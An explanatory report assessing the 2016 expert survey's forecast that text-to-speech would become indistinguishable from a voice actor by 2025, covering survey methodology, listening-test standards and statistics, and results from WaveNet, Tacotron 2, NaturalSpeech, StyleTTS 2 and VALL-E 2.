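# The 2016 Expert Survey's Forecast for Text-to-Speech Indistinguishable from a Voice Actor

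## What the 2016 survey asked and what date it gave

Text-to-speech (TTS) software turns written text into spoken audio. Screen readers, navigation systems and phone menus have used it for decades, but for most of that time it was easy to tell from a human voice. In the spring of 2016, a survey asked machine learning researchers when a computer would be able to read a passage aloud so well that an expert listener could not tell the recording from a voice actor's. The averaged answers gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2025. That year is over, so the forecast can now be assessed.

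The question comes from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (the 2016 survey). Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran it with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans. They wrote to people who had published at the 2015 meetings of NIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 352 of the 1,634 people contacted replied (21%). The answers came in between 3 May and 28 June 2016. DeepMind unveiled WaveNet, its neural speech generator, that September, so hardly any respondents can have heard it.

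Most of the respondents worked in universities. On average, they had spent 8.6 years in the field, compared with 11.1 for the researchers who did not respond, and had been cited less. Grace and colleagues compared the two groups and ruled out any large bias from the traits they had measured. A bigger limitation for this question is that respondents were drawn from machine learning in general and were not chosen for their knowledge of speech synthesis or voice acting.

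The survey's welcome page, reproduced in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, estimated 12 minutes for the whole questionnaire and asked for "current best guesses". One of the seven parts covered predictions about 32 particular tasks, from folding laundry to proving theorems, and each respondent saw four of them at random. If all 352 respondents had answered all four, each task would have received 44 forecasts on average, and the text-to-speech task received 43.

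The read-aloud task was to turn "a written passage" into audio that "can't be distinguished from a voice actor, by an expert listener". Several other tasks came with an example or a note on the state of the art, but this one had neither, which leaves room for dispute over who counts as an expert and how the listening test should be run.

The survey calls a task *feasible* if at least one of the labs with the most money and staff could get it working in under a year, should it choose to. The instructions told respondents to ignore whether any lab would choose to. The forecast therefore concerns what such a lab could do with a year's work, whether or not a finished system exists or is on sale. If a lab shows a system that meets the standard, the task was feasible by that day and may have been feasible well before then. The lack of such a system is weaker evidence that the task isn't feasible,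 because perhaps no lab tried.

Respondents met the question in one of two forms. The fixed-probabilities question asked how many years would pass until the task had a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. The fixed-years question turned this round and asked how likely the task was to be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. (The 2017 paper gives the middle horizon as 25 years, apparently a slip, since AI Impacts' own record of the task questions has 20.)

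The two forms of the question are logically equivalent, since both ask for three points on a curve of rising probability. Yet across most of the survey, people gave later forecasts when asked the fixed-years form, sometimes much later. For sorting pictures of unfamiliar objects into classes, the median answer to the fixed-years form was a 50% chance after ten years, while the median answer to the other form put a 50% chance at 4.5 years.

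The two question formats gave similar forecasts for text-to-speech. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) lists the simple medians, meaning the middle answer to each question taken by itself. Respondents asked when the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90% gave medians of 5, 10 and 15 years. Those asked for the chance within 10, 20 and 50 years gave medians of 50%, 90% and 99%. Both groups' medians therefore put the chance at 50% by 2026, but the first group's reached 90% in 2031 and the second's in 2036.

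That agreement may count in the forecast's favour, but ten years is a very round number, and 15 of the 32 tasks on the same list had a fixed-probabilities median of exactly ten years for even odds. They included assembling any Lego set and outrunning the fastest humans over five kilometres of city streets with a two-legged robot. So many unrelated problems probably did not all look equally distant. More likely, many respondents used "a decade" to mean that a task was hard but foreseeable.

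### How 43 answers became 2025

Grace and colleagues published a date one year earlier than either simple median. Their table of milestones gives reading aloud a "median" of nine years, or 2025. The word is a little misleading here. As AI Impacts explains, it refers to the point at which the average of all respondents' probability curves reaches 50%, not to the middle respondent's answer.

The researchers first fitted a curve to each person's three answers. They used the gamma distribution, a standard choice for waiting times, whose cumulative curve starts at zero, climbs, and levels off towards 100%. Two numbers determine the curve. The *shape* sets how long it stays near zero before climbing, and the *scale* stretches it along the time axis. Two numbers usually can't fit three points exactly, so the curve misses them slightly, and the fitting procedure picks the pair that minimizes the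 sum of the squared misses.

Grace and colleagues then combined the individual curves into one curve, the aggregate forecast. For each future year, they took the mean of the probabilities on all the individual curves. They pooled both forms of the question because they knew of no good reason to trust one over the other.

The mean of the respondents' probability curves need not reach 50% in the same year as the middle respondent's curve. For example, suppose three hypothetical respondents put the chance of success by the ninth year at 95%, 40% and 15%. The mean is 50%, so the aggregate forecast is nine years, even though the middle respondent's estimate is still below 50%. The optimist makes the aggregate date earlier, and a handful of optimists presumably did the same in the actual survey.

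A worked example gives a feel for what such a forecast implies about other dates. It is an illustration fitted to the two sets of simple medians, not the survey's own aggregate, which the researchers built from the individual answers. A gamma curve with shape 7 and scale 1.48 roughly fits the fixed-probabilities medians, and one with shape 3 and scale 3.74 fits the fixed-years medians. For the second curve, the chance that the task has become feasible within *t* years is

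1 − e^(−x) × (1 + x + x²/2), where x = t/3.74.

At nine years, x is 2.41 and the formula gives 43%. For the first curve, x is t/1.48 and the terms in the bracket continue in the same pattern up to x⁶/720. With years counted from the middle of 2016, the two curves and their average give the following values.

| Date | Years elapsed | Shape 7, scale 1.48 | Shape 3, scale 3.74 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
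| End of 2017 | 1.5 | under 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Mid-2022 | 6 | 12% | 22% | 17% |
| Mid-2025 | 9 | 41% | 43% | 42% |
| End of 2026 | 10.5 | 56% | 53% | 55% |

The second curve fits its medians almost perfectly, but the first fits less closely. It gives about 6% at five years (the median respondent said 10%), 51% at ten years and 88% at fifteen.

The average crosses 50% just short of ten years, in 2026, so the example does not reproduce the published nine. Combining the two forms of the question cannot explain the one-year difference, because both sets of medians are at ten years. The difference must come from the spread among individuals, which the medians do not show.

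The example also shows how loose a forecast of "2025" is. Half of the averaged probability falls between about the middle of 2023 and the end of 2029, with a quarter before that range and a quarter after it. In the example, success by the end of 2017 has only about one chance in 250, although the real aggregate probably gave very early dates a higher chance because some respondents expected success early. With a spread this wide and only 43 respondents, the choice between 2025 and 2026 as the headline date hardly matters.

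### The same question in 2022 and 2023

AI Impacts has repeated the survey twice, with the same wording for the read-aloud milestone. The first repeat ran from June to August 2022 and went to authors from the same two conferences, one of which had been renamed from NIPS to NeurIPS. It received 738 responses, a response rate of 17%, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).

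In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the essayist Scott Alexander compares the median forecasts from the two surveys. The date for reading aloud moved from 2026 in the 2016 survey to 2027 in the 2022 survey, so the remaining wait fell from ten years to five. Most of the tasks slipped further, and Alexander put the median slip across all 32 at three years.

The rest of Alexander's table makes it hard to read this as a well-informed forecast that held steady as evidence came in. In 2022, half of the tasks, 16 of the 32, had a median of 2027. Five years had replaced ten as the stock answer. One of the 16 was playing poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker, although a program called Pluribus had beaten a World Series champion, among others, in 2019.

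Poker was still on the list because the surveyors wanted the surveys to match, so they kept every task from 2016, whether or not they would have judged it achieved. The read-aloud milestone's inclusion in the later questionnaires therefore doesn't show that AI Impacts thought it was unmet. The 2027 median is weak evidence too, because the same respondents predicted that something achieved three years earlier was still five years away.

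Perhaps the respondents thought the poker question was a trick, or that they had misread it. Alexander checks this against five milestones that a panel of judges ruled ChatGPT had met. ChatGPT came out about three months after the 2022 survey closed, so those milestones were still open and there was nothing odd about asking when they would be met, yet the median forecasts for them ranged from four to ten years. His explanation is that people without a worked-out view pick a number of years that sounds right for the difficulty of the problem, and pick much the same number whenever they are asked. If so, the 2016 forecasters may have been lucky to be asked at the right time. The explanation only partly fits reading aloud, because the usual answer fell from ten years to five between the surveys.

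The second repeat, in October 2023, was much larger. It drew on six publication venues and got 2,778 responses, with around 250 estimates per task (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023). The aggregate forecast gave AI at least even odds of doing most of the tasks within ten years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) lists the six exceptions, which include wiring a new house and solving a famous open problem in mathematics. Reading aloud is not among them, so its even-odds date was 2033 at the latest.

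The journal version of the paper, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares the 2022 and 2023 answers of people who got the fixed-probabilities question, using trimmed means, which leave out the most extreme answers. On that measure, the wait until even odds for reading aloud was about 1.9 years shorter in 2023. The 95% interval runs from 0.2 years longer to 4.0 years shorter (p = 0.075), so the shift narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The broader sample in 2023 is unlikely to be the cause, because authors from the two original conferences and authors from the four added venues gave even-odds dates for this task less than a tenth of a year apart.

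## How to decide whether the milestone has been met

The read-aloud milestone does not specify a listening test, so anyone judging it has to choose one, and the choice can shift the answer by years. The World Economic Forum's *Google has created an AI that sounds indistinguishable from humans* (January 2018) presented the matter as settled in its headline, but its text mentioned only a claim of "near-human accuracy". Five years later, two people graded the 2016 survey's forecasts, and both judged that AI had not reached the milestone.

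Four phrases in the task allow this kind of disagreement because each has easier and harder readings. The table groups these readings into a loose, a middle and a strict standard.

| Phrase | Loose | Middle | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a written passage" | A sentence or two, chosen by the developer | A page of ordinary prose, chosen by the tester | A whole chapter, chosen to cause trouble |
| "a voice actor" | Anyone reading aloud | A professional giving a competent reading | A professional giving a full performance |
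| "an expert listener" | Members of the public | The typical speech professional | Any expert at all, including the sharpest |
| "can't be distinguished" | Gets ratings as high as a human's | Heard alone, passes for human as often as real speech does | Heard beside a human reading of the same text, can't be picked out |

A real test may mix the columns, for instance by playing professional recordings to untrained listeners.

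### What the four phrases require

The length of the passage matters because every extra sentence is another chance for a mistake. Suppose a system makes an audible mistake in one sentence out of fifty. It will read a single sentence without a mistake 98% of the time, a page of twenty sentences 67% of the time, and a chapter of three hundred about 0.2% of the time. The choice of text also matters, because a developer can pick plain statements, while a sceptical tester would look for harder passages, such as a quarrel between two characters or a sentence whose meaning depends on which word is stressed.

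Long stories were normal material for speech researchers at the time of the survey. In the Blizzard Challenge, a long-running contest, teams build voices from the same data and enter them in a single listening test. The slides for *The Blizzard Challenge 2023* (2023) list British children's audiobooks as the material for 2016. So "passage" could plausibly mean a chapter, though a page is a more ordinary reading.

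Whether the milestone has been met also depends on how much human help is allowed. eLearning Industry's *Do Text-To-Speech Voices Actually Sound Real?*, an article by enthusiasts for the technology, recommends respelling a word such as "aunt" to get the right pronunciation. The survey's task is to turn text into a recording, so a recording that needed such help arguably shouldn't count. On the other hand, a voice actor who mispronounced a name would get a second take.

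For "a voice actor", the best clues are the neighbouring tasks. Grace and colleagues asked for transcription as good as a "typical human" could manage, laundry folding to match the median clothing-store employee, and StarCraft play that beats the best players. For reading aloud they named a profession. That counts against using a bored volunteer as the human yardstick, but it doesn't demand a great performance either, since people who record safety briefings are voice actors too. (A caption in the 2017 paper describes the milestones on its timeline as matching expert or professional performance. This can't settle the point, because the same timeline includes translating about as well as an unskilled bilingual.)

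The survey's task is about telling recordings apart, and two actors will interpret the same page differently, so a dull or odd interpretation fails only if it leads the listener to suspect a machine. The case for a stricter standard comes from people who work in narration. In Literary Hub's *Why AI Narrators Will Never Be Able to Tell a Real Human Story*, a teacher of audiobook narration tells students that the real goal is the subtext, "absorbed through the silences between the words". By that standard, a machine would have to interpret the book.

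The text-to-speech task doesn't name a particular actor, so any convincing professional voice will do. The survey's song-writing task, by contrast, asked for a match to a specific artist, with Taylor Swift as the example. A voice clone, which is a synthetic voice made from recordings of a particular person, also has to sound like that person.

"An expert listener" could be a phonetician, an audio engineer or a speech researcher, and each would notice different things. It could also mean either the typical expert or any single expert, and these are very different standards. In *Beyond Naturalness* (Bamgbose, Shah and colleagues, 2026), three professional linguists checked 860 synthetic clips for ten kinds of fault, many of them planted by the researchers. On a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is what chance would give, their agreement was 0.82 for stress on the wrong syllable, but only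 0.47 for intonation and 0.46 for expressiveness. The linguists were looking for faults, not guessing which clips were human. Still, the result suggests that one expert may catch what two others miss, especially in the qualities that make a reading sound like a performance, so a system that fools the typical expert could still fail with the most perceptive one.

The "can't be distinguished" standard is usually harder for the machine to meet when listeners also hear a human reading of the same text, because small differences in timing, breath or pitch stand out. A recording heard alone only has to be plausible. The task specifies a listener, which implies that people must judge by ear, so software that finds a hidden watermark in the audio wouldn't count as distinguishing the two.

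The year of the test also matters, because listeners learn. *Human or Machine?* (2026) reports a test in which listeners judged even spoken conversations between two real people to be human at most 87% of the time in English and 70% in Chinese. The paper suggests that passing may get harder as the public becomes familiar with AI. Grace and colleagues didn't say whether their expert should have the experience of 2016 or of the year of the test. Someone who has heard synthetic voices daily for years is probably the tougher judge.

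The middle column fits the survey's wording best. The loose standard drops both the professional voice actor and the expert listener, and the strict one adds requirements that Grace and colleagues could have included but didn't. The argument for the middle column is weakest on the phrase "an expert listener", where the strict reading is about as natural.

### The standard listening tests

The most familiar measure of synthetic speech is the mean opinion score (MOS), the average of listeners' ratings. Listeners hear one clip at a time and rate it, usually for naturalness on a scale from 1 to 5. eLearning Industry describes a 2019 test in which the voice company WellSaid Labs asked, "How natural (i.e. human-sounding) is this recording?" Voice actors averaged about 4.5 rather than 5, perhaps because some of their recordings had background noise or mispronunciations.

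The comparative mean opinion score (CMOS) is the average of listeners' ratings of how much better or worse one recording sounds than another of the same text, usually on a scale from −3 to +3. If one recording is human and the other synthetic, a score of zero means that listeners favored neither on average.

In a forced-choice test, the listener also hears a human and a synthetic recording, but has to say which one is human. A listener who guesses will be right about 50% of the time. This test comes closest to the survey's wording, because the listener judges the recording's origin and not its quality.

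The fooling rate is the share of judgements in which a listener mistakes synthetic speech for human speech. *The State Of TTS* (Varadhan, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) measured it by playing single clips and asking listeners whether each came from a person or a machine. The 135 listeners were native speakers of American English recruited online. They were not experts, but they were told to wear headphones, hear each clip to the end and listen for specific flaws, such as a robotic tone or unnatural pauses.

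A fooling rate means little without the matching figure for real speech. On three widely used sets of recordings, listeners judged the real human clips to be human only 71% to 78% of the time. Professional voice actors did no better, at 71% on a set of conversational recordings. So a machine doesn't need 100% to match a person, and 50% is not a pass. If a test contains equal numbers of human and synthetic clips, the share of correct answers is

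50% + (H − F)/2,

where H is the percentage of human clips that listeners call human and F is the fooling rate. With H at 75% and F at 55%, listeners are right 60% of the time. They are down to guessing, on average, only when the two rates are equal.

Synthetic and human speech can get equal MOS ratings and still be distinguishable. Suppose a human recording loses half a point for a noisy room and a synthetic one loses half a point for flat intonation. Both score 4.5, yet anyone who hears them can tell which is which. A CMOS of zero can also hide a clear difference. If half the listeners rate the synthetic voice +2 for its crispness and the other half rate it −2 for the same reason, the average is zero even though every listener heard the difference.

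Listeners can rate a synthetic voice above a human one and still recognise it as synthetic. Mozilla found that some listeners preferred computer voices to an ordinary woman reading aloud, but this doesn't mean that they mistook the computers for people. Varadhan and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the same material, measuring the fooling rate and also using MUSHRA, in which listeners score several versions of a clip against a reference recording. One open-source system scored slightly above the human recordings on MUSHRA, but listeners took it for human only 42% of the time, against 71% for the real speakers. The researchers think that raters reward similarity to the reference and overlook faint digital artefacts, which they do notice when asked to spot a machine.

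Any kind of test result may also fail to replicate. Mieskes and Benz (2023), in *h da@ReproHum*, tried to reproduce a human evaluation of a text-to-speech system and found it less straightforward than they had expected. A single favourable result, especially from the company selling the voice, is therefore weak evidence that the milestone has been met.

### How many trials a ruling needs

If an expert hears 100 pairs of recordings and tries to pick the human one in each, guessing will yield 50 correct answers on average, but luck will push the score up or down. The standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/100), or 5 percentage points, and the usual 95% margin is about twice that, or 10 points either way. An expert who scores 57% may be guessing, or may have a true success rate of 65%.

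A true rate of 60% is a useful target. It is what a listener would get by hearing a telltale flaw in one pair out of five and guessing at the rest. At the usual 5% significance level, the number of trials that gives an 80% chance of detecting such a listener is

n = [(1.96 × √0.25 + 0.84 × √0.24) / 0.10]² ≈ 194.

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detection at 80%. The numbers under the square roots measure the spread of answers at true rates of 50% and 60%, and 0.10 is the gap between those rates.

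Smaller tests usually fail to detect this listener's ability. With 20 trials, a listener needs 15 correct answers to score significantly better than chance, and one with a true rate of 60% does so only about 13% of the time. The other 87% of such tests would end with "no significant difference", even though the listener can hear a difference. A developer who wanted that result could get it most easily by running a small test.

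To show that two recordings are equivalent, the tester decides in advance the largest difference that wouldn't matter, then collects enough data to rule out anything larger. If the tester accepts any true rate of correct answers between 45% and 55%, a standard equivalence test needs about 860 trials for an 80% chance of confirming that the rate is within that range, even when the listener is purely guessing. Widening the range to 40–60% cuts this to about 215 trials, but a listener who can tell the recordings apart in nearly one pair in five, and guesses on the rest, would still fall within it.

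Averaging a panel's scores can also hide an expert who hears the difference. Suppose nine of ten experts guess and the tenth is right 90% of the time. Their average is (9 × 50% + 90%)/10, or 54%. If each expert hears 20 pairs, the panel's margin is about 7 points, so 54% looks like guessing. Yet the tenth expert has picked correctly in about 18 of 20 pairs, which a guesser would match or beat roughly once in 5,000 attempts. The system passes on the middle reading, where the typical expert decides, but fails on the strict one, and this failure is visible only in the individual scores. A careful tester would publish those scores and bring back the best listeners for a second round with new recordings.

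The same caution applies to large crowd tests. Varadhan and colleagues had at least 30 people judge 30 clips from each system, which gave a margin of about 3 points on the standard sets of recordings. That is precise enough to compare the average listener's judgments of human and synthetic speech. But the test can't rule out that a few listeners are nearly always right, and it included no experts.

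### Two rulings from 2023

In a blog post for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Levermore (2023) graded all 32 of the survey's tasks as of February 2023. He judged that AI had achieved ten of them (90% interval 7 to 15), and reading aloud was not among the ten.

To make "feasible" checkable, Levermore counted only achievements that someone had publicly disclosed. He also allowed a year's delay, because a lab that could have done a task within a year at the start of 2022 would have had a result by early 2023. He then compared what was public by early 2023 with the forecasts for 5.5 years after the survey. Levermore says this method probably makes his count conservative.

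Levermore's summary table calls the task "Read aloud better than humans", but the survey asked about speech indistinguishable from a voice actor's. Listeners might prefer a synthetic voice to a human one while easily recognizing it as synthetic, or be unable to tell it from an actor's without preferring it. The label may be shorthand, since Levermore kept the full task descriptions in an appendix. If he applied it literally, his "no" doesn't settle whether the survey's milestone has been met.

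Alexander also marked the task as not yet achieved. His table describes it as producing a recording "indistinguishable from a human", which is an easier task because it leaves out both the voice actor and the expert listener. If he judged that no system had met this looser description, he would also have to conclude that none had met the original. He calls this kind of grading "hard and subjective", and his ruling isn't independent of Levermore's, because the two had exchanged comments on how to grade the tasks.

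A ruling like this can change the forecasters' score considerably. Levermore used the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if AI has achieved the task and 0 if it hasn't, so lower scores are better. He rounded the survey's medians down to the nearest stated figure, so for 5.5 years he used the 10% given for five. The score is then (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01 if the task is unmet and (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 if it is met.

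The rounding hardly matters by comparison. A straight line from there to the 50% given for ten years would put the forecast at 14%, with a squared error of 0.02 if the milestone was not met or 0.74 if it was.

Levermore's average score across all 32 tasks was 0.21. Changing only the ruling on reading aloud would raise it to 0.24. Someone who answered 50% to every question would score 0.25 regardless of the outcomes, so this one judgement about synthetic voices could remove about two-thirds of the experts' lead over that baseline.

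## What developers' own tests showed, from WaveNet to 2024

When the survey ran in spring 2016, engineers had two main ways of making a computer speak. Concatenative synthesis joins short pieces of recorded speech, chosen from a large database of one person's voice, but listeners could often hear the joins. In statistical parametric synthesis, a model trained on recordings predicts numbers that describe the pitch of the voice, how noisy it is, and how the throat and mouth shape it, typically every five milliseconds. A program called a vocoder then turns these numbers into audio. Parametric systems were small and could change voice easily, but they often sounded muffled, partly because the models smoothed away fine detail.

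### WaveNet, September 2016

About ten weeks after the survey closed, van den Oord, Dieleman and colleagues (2016), in *WaveNet*, described a system that needed neither stored fragments nor a vocoder. They worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. Digital audio is a long list of numbers, called samples, that give the height of the sound wave at successive instants. WaveNet generates 16,000 of them for each second of speech, and it predicts each one from those before it. The probability of a whole recording is therefore a product of single steps:

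p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(x_T | x₁, …, x_(T−1)),

where the bar means "given". A sample normally takes one of 65,536 values. The researchers cut this to 256 levels, spaced more finely for quiet sounds, so at each step the network only has to give 256 probabilities.

To predict well, the network needs a long stretch of past sound, which it gets through *dilated causal convolutions*. "Causal" means that each prediction depends only on earlier samples. Without dilation, each layer might add only one more sample of history, so reaching back even a fraction of a second would take thousands of layers. Dilation spreads the inputs out. The bottom layer combines adjacent samples, the next combines results two samples apart, and the spacing keeps doubling until it reaches 512. Ten layers then cover 1,024 samples, or 64 milliseconds. Repeating the pattern extends the reach, and the text-to-speech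 version covered 240 milliseconds.

Without text as input, WaveNet produced smooth babble made of invented words. To generate speech from text, van den Oord and colleagues conditioned it on features of the text, such as the current speech sound, whether the syllable is stressed and where it falls in the phrase. Separate models predicted how long each sound should last and how the pitch should move. Without the pitch predictions, WaveNet sometimes stressed the wrong words, probably because it used only the previous quarter of a second of audio, which is too short to track pitch across a sentence.

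WaveNet generated speech slowly because it had to finish each sample before starting the next. Ten seconds of speech took 160,000 consecutive runs of the network. Training didn't have this limit, because the true samples were all known and a computer could work on every prediction at once.

In the listening test, paid native speakers recruited online rated the naturalness of 100 new sentences, hearing each clip by itself. The researchers discarded ratings from people without headphones, about 40% of the total. The MOS results were as follows.

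| | US English | Mandarin |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parametric | 3.67 | 3.79 |
| Concatenative | 3.86 | 3.47 |
| WaveNet | 4.21 | 4.08 |
| Natural speech | 4.55 | 4.21 |

In English, the best earlier system scored 0.69 points below natural speech and WaveNet scored 0.34 below, so WaveNet closed 51% of the gap. In Mandarin, it reduced the gap from 0.42 points to 0.13, or by 69%.

Both human voices belonged to professional speakers, which makes them a suitable comparison for the read-aloud milestone. The test was otherwise easier than the milestone requires, because it used single sentences and untrained listeners. Even so, WaveNet scored a third of a point below the human speaker in English. Van den Oord and colleagues also played clips in pairs, but only to compare synthesizers with each other.

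When the respondents made their forecasts, the best English system was twice as far behind human speech as it was by September. The state of the art they knew was out of date within weeks. Half the work of matching human speech was not necessarily done, though, since the last faults may be the hardest to remove.

### Tacotron 2, December 2017

WaveNet still relied on elaborate text analysis and a pronunciation dictionary. *Tacotron* (Wang, Skerry-Ryan and colleagues, March 2017) replaced much of this with a single network that learned to turn letters into speech. Its MOS was only 3.82, and its method of producing the final sound left audible artefacts.

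That December, *Natural TTS Synthesis by Conditioning WaveNet on Mel Spectrogram Predictions* (Shen, Pang and colleagues, 2017) described Tacotron 2, in which another Google team joined the two approaches. One network encodes the letters and predicts a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy a sound has at each frequency from moment to moment. The spectrogram has 80 frequency bands, spaced to give more detail to the low frequencies that matter most for understanding speech, and a new column every 12.5 milliseconds. The network predicts one column at a time, while an attention mechanism keeps track of its place in the text so that it doesn't skip or repeat words. A modified WaveNet then turns the finished spectrogram into a sound wave.

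Shen and colleagues trained Tacotron 2 on 24.6 hours of speech from one professional speaker and tested it on 100 sentences held back from training. Raters from an online service gave it a MOS of 4.53, against 4.58 for the speaker's recordings. The margins of error were about 0.07 and 0.05, so the difference was not statistically significant. Raters then compared the synthetic and human versions of each sentence side by side, giving 800 ratings. The CMOS was −0.27, with a margin of error of 0.16, which is a small but statistically significant preference for the human. In their comments, raters mainly mentioned occasional mispronunciations.

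Tacotron 2 matched a professional about eighteen months after the survey on the loosest reading of "can't be distinguished", which requires only equal ratings. It failed a stricter reading because listeners who could compare the two versions heard a difference. Google's researchers published this result the month before the World Economic Forum's headline about a Google AI "indistinguishable from humans" appeared.

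Longer passages would have given listeners more faults to notice. Shen and colleagues checked the system's readings of another 100 sentences by hand and found mispronunciations in six and unnatural prosody, such as misplaced emphasis or odd pitch, in 23. If faults occurred at those rates in ordinary prose, and independently from sentence to sentence, a page of twenty sentences would have a 29% chance of containing no mispronunciations and about a 0.5% chance of containing no unnatural prosody. The system did worse on unfamiliar material, with its MOS falling to 4.15 on 37 news headlines, partly because of trouble with names. The researchers had also made the task easier by spelling out numbers as words beforehand.

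### NaturalSpeech, May 2022

More than four years later, in *NaturalSpeech*, Tan, Chen and colleagues at Microsoft (2022) proposed that a system has human-level quality on a given test set if its scores show no statistically significant difference from those of the matching human recordings. They asked for at least 50 sentences, each judged by about 20 native speakers. They also asked for side-by-side comparison, because they found ordinary MOS not sensitive enough. For example, an existing system called VITS had a MOS of 4.49, which was not significantly different from the human 4.52, but judges who compared the two directly rated VITS 0.19 lower, a highly significant gap.

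NaturalSpeech is built around a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data and restore it. One part compresses recorded speech into codes, and another rebuilds the sound wave from them. A third learns to predict suitable codes from the text alone. When the system reads a new sentence, it uses the predicted codes and doesn't need the part that compresses recordings.

Generating speech from text is difficult because a recording contains much that the text doesn't determine, such as pauses and changes of pitch. To reduce this mismatch, Tan and colleagues trained the text part on 200 million sentences of news to improve its representation of language, and they simplified the speech codes so that there was less to predict. They also trained the stages together, so that each learned to work with the imperfect output of the one before.

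The test used LJSpeech, a public collection of about 24 hours of audiobook clips read by one woman. Twenty judges rated each of 50 sentences, and the CMOS was −0.01. The difference was far from significant (p = 0.69) on a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether paired ratings consistently favor one side. The MOS was also nearly equal, at 4.56 for the system and 4.58 for the reader.

The same set-up had detected VITS's deficit of 0.19, so it would probably have detected a similar gap here, though it could have missed a smaller one. The judges also left out human recordings with strange rhythms. When Tan and colleagues included them in a test, the machine scored 0.09 higher than the human recordings.

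NaturalSpeech was compared with recordings from LJSpeech, which come from LibriVox, whose readers are volunteers. WaveNet and Tacotron 2 were compared with professionals. LJSpeech's 13,100 clips average under seven seconds, so listeners did not have to judge long passages. NaturalSpeech had thus matched a competent volunteer on single sentences, as rated by native speakers who were judging quality rather than trying to identify the machine. Tan and colleagues left expressive voices and long audiobook readings, which are much of what voice actors do, for future work.

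### StyleTTS 2, June 2023

Li, Han and colleagues (2023) at Columbia University then went beyond claiming parity, reporting in *StyleTTS 2* that listeners preferred their system to the human reader of LJSpeech.

StyleTTS 2 generates a separate speaking style for each text. A *style vector*, a fixed-length list of numbers, represents everything about the delivery apart from the words, including rhythm, emphasis and speed. The system produces this vector by diffusion, which starts with random numbers and removes the noise in a few steps, guided by the text. It then uses the vector to set the length and pitch of each sound and to generate the audio. Because the starting numbers are random, the system can read the same sentence in different ways, as a person would.

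The researchers also trained StyleTTS 2 against a classifier that distinguished synthetic clips from real ones. They built the classifier by adding a small network to WavLM, a model already trained on 94,000 hours of speech. StyleTTS 2 learned to produce speech that the classifier labeled as real.

The listeners were native English speakers in the United States, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Each clip had 20 raters after checks for inconsistent answers. The raters compared pairs of clips on a scale from −6 to +6, twice the usual width. On LJSpeech, the system scored +0.28 against the human recordings (p = 0.021). On VCTK, a collection of short readings by 109 speakers with various accents, it scored −0.02 (p = 0.63).

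A significant lead over a human shows that listeners heard a difference. But the instructions defined naturalness partly as sounding like a native speaker "from a human source", so these raters may have thought the machine sounded more human. Li and colleagues suspect that the test was unfair to the audiobook's narrator. A sentence cut from the middle of an audiobook keeps an intonation that suited the story, and it can sound strange by itself. One rater complained that some clips sounded "like an actor auditioning for a role". Raters in such a test could mark down a voice actor's performance for qualities that would make it convincing in context.

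The study also casts some doubt on NaturalSpeech's parity with human speech. Li and colleagues' raters preferred StyleTTS 2 to NaturalSpeech by 1.07 points, but to the human by only 0.28. The difference would put NaturalSpeech about 0.8 points behind the human on this wide scale, or 0.4 on the usual one, whereas Tan and colleagues had found almost no gap. This estimate is rough, because comparative scores need not add up and only 20 NaturalSpeech clips were available, but it suggests that a system one set of judges rates equal to a human may not be rated equal by another.

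StyleTTS 2 did better than its predecessors with unfamiliar text. On 40 sentences from other books read by the LJSpeech narrator, it scored 3.87, while her recordings scored 3.70. It fell short of real recordings when imitating a new speaker from a three-second sample, scoring 4.15 for naturalness against their 4.60. That shortfall matters less for the milestone, which any convincing professional voice would satisfy.

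The researchers reported that whole passages sounded inconsistent when the system chose a new style for every sentence, and monotonous and robotic when it kept one style throughout. To fix this, they blended each sentence's style with that of the sentence before. They published a sample paragraph made this way, but their comparisons with human speech used separate clips.

### VALL-E 2, June 2024

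Microsoft researchers then claimed parity for the harder task of speaking in a voice absent from the system's training data. *VALL-E 2* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) generates speech much as a chatbot generates text. An audio codec, a program that compresses sound, turns a recording into a sequence of discrete codes, eight for each time step. Given a text and the codes for a few seconds of someone's voice, one network continues the sequence by predicting the first code of each step, and another predicts the remaining seven. The codec's decoder turns the codes back into sound.

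The original VALL-E chose each code at random according to its predicted probability, which sometimes caused errors. Restricting the choice to the most likely codes made the output more stable but could make the model repeat itself endlessly. VALL-E 2 normally picks from the most likely codes and switches to the original method when a code has appeared too often in the recent output. Chen and colleagues also tried predicting codes in groups, which shortens the sequence and speeds up generation.

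The developers trained the system on 50,000 hours of LibriVox audiobooks and recruited 20 native speakers of American English online to judge it. The test on LibriSpeech, another LibriVox collection, used 40 clips, one per speaker, from recordings of four to ten seconds. The version that did not group codes scored +0.033 against the human recordings, and the version that grouped them in pairs scored −0.167, so only the first matched the human readers. On VCTK, with 60 speakers, the version without grouping scored between +0.079 and +0.207, depending on the length of the voice sample it received.

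Chen and colleagues gave no significance test or margin of error for these comparisons. Tacotron 2's side-by-side test, with 800 ratings, had a margin of about 0.16. If the margins here were similar, only the +0.207 result would be clearly above zero, and the LibriSpeech result would fit a small lead for either side.

The VCTK recordings may also be easy to beat. The original VALL-E outscored them by 0.03 to 0.14, although it was 0.27 behind the human readers on LibriSpeech. VALL-E 2 was also less reliable than the human readers on VCTK. When speech-recognition software transcribed single attempts at each text, its word error rate there was between 0.9% and 3.3%, against 0.3% for the humans. On LibriSpeech, both had a rate of around 1.6%.

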